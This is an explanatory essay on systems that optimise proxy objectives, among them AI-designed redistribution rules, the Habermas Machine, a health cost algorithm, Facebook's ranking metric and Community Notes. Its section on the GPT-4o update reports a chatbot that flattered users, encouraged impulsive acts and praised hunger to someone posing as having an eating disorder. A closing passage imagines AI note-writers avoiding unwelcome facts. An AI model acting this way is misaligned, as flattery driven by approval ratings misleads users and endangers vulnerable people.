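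The objective was the expected number of votes from the four virtual players in a contest against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament. The researchers then tested the resulting rule on new participants, who played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted for one. Each rule's chance of being used in a final, paid block equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

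The trained rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule and 54.5% of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule. The last figure varied with the starting positions. Koster and colleagues' preprint reports that it was 64.5% when all players started equal, but only 43.5% when the tail players received 2 coins each. The virtual players had given the trained rule between 51% and 52% in both cases, so simulated votes were a rough guide to real ones.

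Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the system's rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. It redistributes towards the poor and penalises free riders, people who benefit from the fund without contributing much. Koster and colleagues gave the system no memory of earlier rounds, partly so that they could describe in words the rule it learned.

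The researchers also tested whether imitating real people mattered, by training a second rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When players started unequal, this rule paid mostly the tail players, who hold three of the four votes. Head players soon stopped contributing and the group earned less. Of the 736 people who tried both trained rules, 57.2% preferred the first.

In a final experiment, the researchers recruited 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The trained rule still won 62.4% of the votes. The referees had not rewarded tail players enough for contributing generously from the little they had. They had also practised on only three games with virtual players, while the system had learned from many thousands.

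It is less clear that the votes measured justice. In a survey after the vote, players said which rule was fairer, which encouraged collaboration and which would leave them better off. Their answers about fairness predicted their votes, but their answers about personal gain predicted them far better. A majority for the trained rule is therefore mainly evidence that most players thought they would do better under it.

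### Keeping a shared pool going

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used earnings instead of votes as the objective in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. In their game, four players depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager allocates units from the pool to the players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%. The pool cannot exceed 200 units, and allocations stop permanently if it runs out. If the manager hands out the whole pool, players have to return about 71% of it (1/1.4) to refill it.

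The researchers trained a system to act as the manager. Its objective was the number of units that players kept, added up over all players and rounds. It had no term for equality or for keeping everyone in the game. They compared it with simple rules that allocate to player *i*

e_i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c_i/C

R is the size of the pool, c_i is the amount the player returned in the previous round, and C is the total all players returned in that round. If *w* is 1, everyone gets an equal share, and a selfish player can keep all of theirs while the others refill the pool. If *w* is 0, shares are proportional to what players returned, so anyone who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, has nothing to return, and stays out for the rest of the game.

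As before, the researchers trained the system on virtual players that imitated people, then tested it on real people. In the first test, 640 people in 160 groups played 40 rounds without knowing how many there would be. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in players' total earnings. It runs from 0, when everyone earns the same, towards 1, when one person earns everything.

| Allocation rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
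|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained system | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Groups with the trained system earned about two and a half times as much as groups under the proportional rule, which had the second-highest earnings. Inequality was lowest under the equal and mixed rules, but mostly because nobody in those groups earned much.

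The system managed this by adjusting its offers to the size of the pool. When the pool was low, it gave most to the players who returned most. It often excluded players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. When the pool was nearly full, it shared more equally. Exclusion helped to build up the pool, which later allowed more equal sharing. However, the system kept all four players to the end only slightly more often than the mixed rule did, and the average number of active players did not differ significantly between the two.

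Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It uses the formula above but sets *w* to (R/200)²². With 180 units in the pool, *w* is only about 0.1, so allocations are almost proportional. With 190 units it is about 0.3, and with a full pool everyone gets an equal share. They compared this rule with a retrained version of the system, using 80 groups for each. The system produced higher earnings, while the simple rule produced less inequality. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again.

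So people preferred the arrangement that earned them less, which suggests that they cared about something total earnings didn't measure. But the researchers explained to players how the simple rule worked, and told the system's players only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. People may have preferred the simple rule partly because it was explained to them.

The game cannot show whether it is just to exclude people who are unable to contribute. Almost every player who received an allocation could have returned most of it, and exclusion meant missing a few minutes of play. A tenant, however, may miss her rent because she has lost her job. If the housing office stopped her repairs for five months to encourage payment, it would be punishing her for something she could not change, and the house would get worse in the meantime. A rule based only on the amounts people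 return would treat her the same as a tenant who chose not to pay.

### Statements that a group will endorse

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Groups of about five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another. Each person privately writes a short opinion, and the machine drafts statements on behalf of the group. Participants rank the drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements, which the participants also rank. One question takes about 15 minutes.

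The machine has two parts, both based on Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The first has 70 billion parameters and generates 16 candidate group statements. The researchers trained it on examples that earlier participants had rated highly. The second is a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on earlier participants' rankings. It predicts how strongly a participant would agree with each candidate, based on her opinion and, later, her criticism.

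These predictions give the machine a likely ranking for each participant. It uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time, to combine the rankings. A statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. If there is no such statement, the method compares chains of majority wins. Near-copies of a statement do not split its vote, which is useful because a language model often produces similar drafts.

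The machine therefore maximises support in a simulated election with one equal vote per person. Rankings don't record how strongly anyone objects, so a statement that three people out of five put first wins even if the other two find it intolerable. Those two can object only in the round of criticism, and the revised statements then go through the same kind of election.

The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for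 length. This test left out the round of criticism, and the mediators were not professionals.

Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Tessler and colleagues write in their summary that the judges also rated them fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in the judges' ratings of whether statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

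The criticisms improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so another experiment included some revised statements that did not use participants' criticisms. Participants ranked these lower than the statements that did.

To measure division, the researchers asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high." If four members of a group agreed and one disagreed, the group's agreement was 80 minus 20, or 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. It also rose in the earlier comparison when a human mediator's statement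 won, so the gain may come from this kind of mediation rather than anything special about the machine.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation had recruited to match the British population. Agreement also rose in the assembly, and on five of nine questions the views of different groups tended to shift in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between these shifts and any bias in the machine's statements. But the assembly heard no experts and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group's agreed statement may repeat a false belief that its members share.

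### Why the results may not carry over

Players in the two games had a goal that everyone understood, because coins turned into pay. Applicants to the housing office want different things, such as a ground-floor flat, a place near a particular school or an apology for a lost file. No formula converts these into a common payout, so the office could not build virtual applicants as Koster and colleagues built virtual players. It also would not have thousands of completed games from which to learn how people respond to each rule.

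The experiments were also short. In the shared-pool study, earnings under the retrained system continued to rise when groups played three games in a row, which suggests that players did not learn to exploit it, but all three games took place in a single sitting. Tessler and colleagues surveyed participants immediately after the session, so their results do not show whether people still agreed a month later or would accept a policy based on their statement.

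Everyone who took part had volunteered and could leave, and the general public may be less willing to join. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less inclined to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study did not show them what such a system can produce, so their views might change with experience. If sceptics stay away, however, the group's agreement will not include them, and readers will not be able to tell from a high endorsement rate that they are missing.

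Group size is another limit. Tessler and colleagues tested their method on small groups but think it could extend to hundreds of people, since newer language models can read a thousand opinions at once. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The housing office could fairly easily gather opinions from the 3,000 households on its list, but many applicants would not have time to criticise successive drafts.

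Endorsement is still a proxy, and these systems did not optimise it very hard. The Habermas Machine picks the best of 16 drafts, whereas Gao and colleagues considered up to 60,000 answers in their work on reward models. A developer who trained the machine much harder on predicted endorsement might get statements too vague for anyone to reject. Any group of tenants would probably endorse "The council should treat all applicants fairly", for example, but that statement would not settle who gets the next flat. Tessler and colleagues partly guard against this by also collecting quality ratings and having real participants make the final choice.

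### When a majority wrongs a minority

A rule that took everything from one player in the investment game and gave it to the other three could, in principle, win 75% of the votes, more than the trained rule won in any condition. The second trained rule came close to this strategy when it neglected the head player. It failed only because that player, though outnumbered three to one, controlled much of the money and could stop contributing.

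Most minorities that need protection have no such power. Suppose sitting tenants vote on whether newcomers to the district may join the housing list. The newcomers have nothing to withhold, and excluding them leaves more flats for everyone else. A system trained on the tenants' votes would rate exclusion as popular, and exclusion would not cause the falling returns that made the same approach fail in the game.

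Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They consider the problem less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged one, as they do in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities. In their preprint, they mention hard limits and softer penalties as ways to do this but recommend neither. They also reject government by AI. They think the system should propose rules, while people choose the rival rules, inspect what the system has learned and leave the decision to elected representatives.

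These safeguards are sensible, but they can't come from votes, because someone has to decide before training which minorities to protect and how much popularity to give up for it. Like an omitted attribute, a group that nobody lists isn't taken into account. Inspection is more useful against unforeseen harm, since an official who reads in the rule that newcomers get no flats can object even if nobody anticipated that result. This works only if the rule is simple enough to read, as it was in the investment game.

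The Habermas Machine offers more direct evidence about minorities. Tessler and colleagues used another language model to place each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. In the statements revised after criticism, the weight rose to 36%. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this as over-weighting, but someone who thinks minorities usually get too little attention might consider it fair.

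People moved towards the majority even though the statements moved towards the minority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. The majority may have had better arguments. The measure registers how far a statement leans towards one side, but not whether it includes a particular reason. If two tenants oppose a new building because it has no lift, a statement could lean towards their position without mentioning the lift.

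### Agreement between unequal people

Agreement can be a poor objective even when nobody loses a vote. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want people to steer deliberation towards consensus, and that a machine which optimises for consensus may interfere with people's freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the method of combining opinions all carry assumptions about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warn that treating political conflict as a technical problem can take the politics out of it and weaken the organisations that stand between citizens and the state.

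Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out several views, and that people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. They call this "settled disagreement", and think it can give a group shared information to use in later decisions. This answers part of Volpe's objection, because a statement can win without anyone changing sides. But the machine selects whichever statement participants are likely to rank higher, and nothing in that objective favours an honest account of disagreement over a bland compromise.

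Private writing protects people from some kinds of pressure. Nobody can interrupt a shy participant, and every predicted ranking counts equally. But participants never interact directly, which is why *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure a very controlled form of deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, accepts the statistics but asks for AI that strengthens the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues agree that their method may lose the chance to build such relationships. This could be a serious loss for tenants, who often gain influence by discovering a common complaint and organising around it.

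Giving participants equal votes also does little about unequal power between them outside the procedure. Suppose four tenants and their landlord use the machine to discuss repairs. Each has one vote, but the tenants may fear eviction if the landlord recognises their complaints, so they write mild opinions. The machine then drafts a mild statement that all five endorse, and the reward model has predicted everyone's ranking correctly. The poor mothers in Arnstein's surveys, who asked only for playgrounds, were in a similar position.

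Tessler and colleagues recommend using the machine within a larger process, with a balanced group of participants who contribute in good faith. They also mention that real assemblies use expert testimony as a safeguard. An independent adviser could tell the tenants which repairs the law requires, and a guarantee against eviction would make it safer to ask for them. The housing office would still control what happens next, and if it can publish the agreed statement and ignore it, consultation gives the tenants no power over their repairs.

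## What deployed systems show

The experiments described so far lasted from a few minutes to six months, and the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. Deployed systems run for years and affect people who never volunteered for a study. Outsiders usually see only part of what happened and often have to rely on documents the company wrote for itself or chose to publish.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

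Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complex needs. Commercial software helps choose the patients by giving each one a risk score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients scoring at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, while doctors advised on those between the 55th and 96th.

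The programmes were meant for patients with high future health needs. As Obermeyer (2024) told a Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, no health dataset has a variable for such needs, so the developers predicted future costs instead. Needs and costs are strongly correlated, since sick people generally cost more. But suppose two women have the same heart failure and diabetes. One sees a specialist every month and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $5,000. The software correctly predicts a lower cost for the second woman and ranks her lower, although she is just as ill and gets less treatment.

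Black patients' medical costs more often understated how sick they were, which lowered the risk scores the software gave them. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* lists some of the reasons the researchers suggested. Black patients are more likely to be poor, and poorer patients use medical services less, even when insured, because of where they live and the limits on their time. Among patients at the 97th percentile of risk scores, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Only 17.7% of the patients the software automatically identified for extra care were black, and the researchers calculated that this would have been 46.5% without the bias.

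The software would have passed an obvious fairness check. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the scores were well calibrated for predicting cost. An auditor with only the billing data would have found nothing wrong. The researchers could see the problem because they also had medical records, with diagnoses and test results. NIHCM reports that their sample consisted of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients.

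The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Government Technology quotes the study as reporting an 84% reduction in bias, while Chicago Booth gives 86%. Most of the reduction came from changing what the software predicted, and costs stayed in the target because they partly indicate need.

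The 46.5% is a calculation of whom the software would have selected, and nobody observed whether those patients became healthier in the programme. The new target may still make someone who rarely sees a doctor look healthier than she is, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. The findings also come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, although the study's researchers considered the approach typical of the industry.

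The study had not named the product, but within days New York regulators identified it as one made by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. They told the company to stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth defended the product, the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). More than four years later, Obermeyer told the senators that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied were still in use.

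Obermeyer asked the public health programmes to use their buying power. He said developers should not be able to sell software that predicts costs as a predictor of need, and that its accuracy should be tested on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. Buyers could do this without seeing how the software works. Obermeyer disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such tests for free.

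Later research suggests a partial remedy for organisations that have only the proxy. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) questioned the usual advice to give a model all the available data. Let *Y* be true need and *X* the information that two models share. The simple model uses only *X* and makes prediction *S*, while the fuller model uses extra information as well and makes prediction *F*. If both predict the proxy as well as their information allows, then

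E[(F − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] ≥ −2 E[Cov(F, Y | X)]

The left side is the fuller model's extra error about true need. If, among patients with the same current health, those whom the fuller model scores higher tend to need less care, the covariance is negative and the right side is positive. The extra information then makes the model worse at finding need, even as it gets better at predicting costs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on data that the 2019 researchers had released, in which synthetic values replaced the real ones to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted costs. One used all 150 available variables, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the programme had, the simpler model selected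 more of these patients and more black patients.

Somebody still has to know, or assume, how each variable relates to true need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a statistical method could identify which of three targets would produce the least bias from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The housing office could do something similar before ranking buildings for renovation by past repair bills. Those bills leave out leaks that tenants have given up reporting, so an inspector would need to visit a sample of buildings where few people complain.

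### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Publishers and political parties closely watch what a social media feed rewards, whereas patients did not change their behaviour to suit the health algorithm.

Platforms had tried to measure more than clicks before 2018. From 2012 to 2016, YouTube worked towards a billion hours of viewing a day, but around 2015 it began adding measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility", according to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. When it penalised clickbait, engagement fell and then recovered within a few months. YouTube has not explained what the two measures contain, so outsiders can't judge whether they worked. For years, Facebook had asked a panel of thousands of users which content they found most meaningful. Users helped supply the data through this panel but had no part in choosing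 the goal.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the ranked list of posts each user sees, would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) promised more posts from friends and family, and more posts that "inspire back-and-forth discussion in the comments". The company cited research suggesting that people felt better after talking to others online and worse after passive scrolling. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. A related change to video had already cut time spent by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

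Facebook also had a business motive, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The new measure was therefore a proxy for both well-being and the health of the business. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the points the measure assigned in the first half of 2018.

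| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units. Facebook could multiply the points by a number for the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If likes from friends count in full, a photograph that 100 friends like scores 100. A post on which 20 strangers each leave one long insult scores 180 (20 comments × 30 points × 0.3), because the formula counts comments regardless of whether they are kind.

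Staff had a little over a month to set these numbers. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People said who interacted with them mattered more than how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would then write. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed limited, since the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

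The change mostly succeeded by the company's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and generally raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive articles were spreading furthest. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In November an internal analysis found that links to BuzzFeed and many other publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated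 that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement.

One of the repairs employees proposed was to stop boosting posts that the software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. In early tests on posts about civic matters and health, this reduced false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020. The head of the team proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the company's abbreviation for the new measure, which employees suspected of causing the harm.

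The "angry" emoji was easier to deal with. Like every other emoji reaction, it originally counted as much as five likes. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts which drew it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut its weight to 1.5 and, in autumn 2020, planned to cut it to zero. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active. Facebook had been far from the Pareto frontier, since it could reduce the harm without losing engagement.

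Other corrections failed because some scores were so high. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its algorithms classed as bad, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top. The meaning of an emoji also varied between countries. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, yet at the end of 2019 it still added as many points to a post's score as any other reaction.

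Facebook defended both the aim and the method. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested several versions of the change before launch, and that it was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already affected ranking. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. In August 2021, however, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

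Stone's point is serious because other things were changing too. Insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence, and the clashes could explain much of that rise. Fourteen months after the change, divisive topics and angry reactions dominated many pages, but Nieman Lab noted at the time that this might have happened regardless of the algorithm. Peretti had traffic to protect, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has good reason to blame the platform. The stated purpose of the change was to improve well-being, but Facebook published no evaluation of whether it did.

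The documents are more useful on whether publishers and parties adapt, which the randomised tests of feeds were too small to show. Facebook changed the rule for everyone, and people in several countries who posted for a living independently told the company that they had become more negative in response. These are self-reports, but they describe what one would expect if the rule rewarded arguments.

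### The GPT-4o update

Facebook took more than two years to stop counting angry reactions in a post's favour. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of finishing its release on 25 April 2025. The update had made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT praised hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations.

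OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

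Separate tests can miss a fault that appears only when changes are combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. At 30%, the flattering one scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.8. If the share starts at 10% and two changes each add ten percentage points, each would look harmless when tested alone, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead.

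Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests that decided whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so it was poorly suited to showing that users' approval had become a poor guide to how well the model behaved.

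The best warning came from experienced OpenAI staff who talk to each new model at length. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. Managers chose the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

After the release, staff watched how people used the model and read their feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over the model's personality.

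The second account is mainly about who can stop a release. OpenAI said it would treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes make it easier to stop an optimiser from causing harm that its objective leaves out, but only if testers notice the harm and managers agree to delay a release based on testers' impressions.

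The account is unusually detailed, but OpenAI was investigating itself. The company says that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It would have to retrain the model without each change in turn to measure how much each one contributed, and it has published no such comparison. It also did not estimate how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had acted on bad advice. The strongest support for its explanation comes from the randomised tests of sycophancy, in which people gave higher ratings to a model that took their side.

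### Community Notes

Facebook's points rewarded people for reacting, and ChatGPT's buttons recorded whether one user approved. Community Notes, a feature of X, uses approval differently. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

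The core of the system is an equation that predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the general level of ratings, and i_u allows for some raters being more generous than others. The software gives each rater and each note a position on a scale of viewpoints, f_u and f_n, which it infers from the ratings alone. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of a note's appeal that viewpoint and generosity do not explain. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values that is heavier on i_n than on f_u and f_n, so it attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint where it can. In the basic version of the system, a note needs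 an i_n of about 0.4 to appear.

Suppose that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u is 0), and 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 while 10 have a viewpoint of −1. The example leaves out the penalty for simplicity. All 90 raters on the larger side rate note A helpful, and all 10 on the smaller side rate it unhelpful. Note B gets an average rating of 0.7 from each side.

| | Average rating | Viewpoint of note (f_n) | Remaining appeal (i_n) | Shown? |
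|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For note A, 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 gives the larger side's rating of 1, and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 gives the smaller side's rating of 0. A simple average would have chosen note A. Under the bridging rule, the majority can't get a note approved by numbers alone, which gives minorities some protection against the problem they face in vote-maximising systems. But the rule protects a group only if its disagreement is measured on the scale. A small religious community that rates like everyone else on most subjects would have no protection on the one subject that concerns it.

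The objective also does not measure whether a note is true. X hopes that people who usually disagree will agree mainly on notes that are accurate and well sourced. The system would still approve a false note that both sides find plausible and reject a true one that half the raters refuse to accept.

The notes that pass seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, a subject experts can check. Allen and colleagues (2024) examined a sample of displayed notes about the vaccines for JAMA and judged about 97% to be accurate. Because they sampled only displayed notes, they could not tell how many accurate notes the system had held back. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued the year before, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election. It found that 74% had no correction visible to all users, although volunteers had proposed accurate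 notes. The group chose the posts itself, so the figure does not describe X as a whole.

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,810 Americans. Participants on both the left and the right trusted community notes more than simple labels saying that a post was misleading. The researchers attribute this mainly to the explanations in the notes rather than to greater trust in volunteers, so a professional fact-checker who gave reasons might do about as well. People's trust may have been deserved, since the displayed notes on vaccines were mostly right, but the experiment measured only the trust.

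Speed is the main weakness, because a note needs ratings from both sides before it can appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that reposts fell by nearly half once a post carried a note. The reduction over the whole life of a post was much smaller, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts overall after X introduced the feature. Both results can be true if notes reduce the spread of the posts that carry them, but arrive late and never appear on most misleading posts.

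Other companies have nevertheless copied the design. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it would replace its independent fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. That spring it began tests using the algorithm X had published. Corrections could now come later on posts that the fact-checkers would have reached first, or not at all where the two sides don't agree.

Since July 2025, X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting people build AI programs that write them, while human ratings still decide which ones appear. More notes could mean faster corrections, but volunteers, whose time is limited, would have more drafts to read. A developer could also train a model to please both sides using millions of past ratings, far more feedback than a volunteer gets from writing a few notes a month. Such a model might write clear, accurate notes because raters like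 them, but it might also learn to avoid any fact that one side dislikes, or to cite respectable-looking sources that few raters will open.

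## Asking the public to set the objective

Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of users before it gave points for "meaningful" interactions, but its staff chose the goal and set the points. Other organisations have let outsiders write part of the objective. How much control this gives people depends on who takes part, what they may decide, how developers turn their answers into a working rule, and who can override it.

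### A rule built by a food charity's stakeholders

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations. They often chose organisations that were convenient or came to mind, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance efficiency (short drives) against equity (more food for organisations in greater need). Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would favour places that need the food less.

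*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how 23 stakeholders worked on this balance over a year. Three were the staff who oversaw the matching. Six donors, six volunteers and eight people from recipient organisations joined after answering an email from the charity. All but one of the 23 were white, and the people who ate the food did not take part. The researchers explained that these people rarely knew where the food came from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

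Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get a donation. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since their last donation. From these choices, software learned how much weight the participant gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then chose which of the two models better expressed their beliefs. Ten chose the learned model and five their own rule. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted participants' answers 83% of the time on average, and the handwritten rules 78%. One participant's learned model was right only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

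The answers depended on how the researchers asked the question. One member of staff thought about daily problems such as travel time when she compared pairs, but wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas. The rule appealed to her as an ideal, but she chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. If the researchers had asked her only for a rule, the software would have recorded a stronger commitment to equity.

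For each donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients. The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives the last recipient on each list no points, the next one up one point, and so on, and then adds up each recipient's points. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three people shared the staff's 46%, so each had about five times as much influence as someone from a recipient organisation. Nearly all participants wanted the staff to have the largest share, because the staff knew the whole operation.

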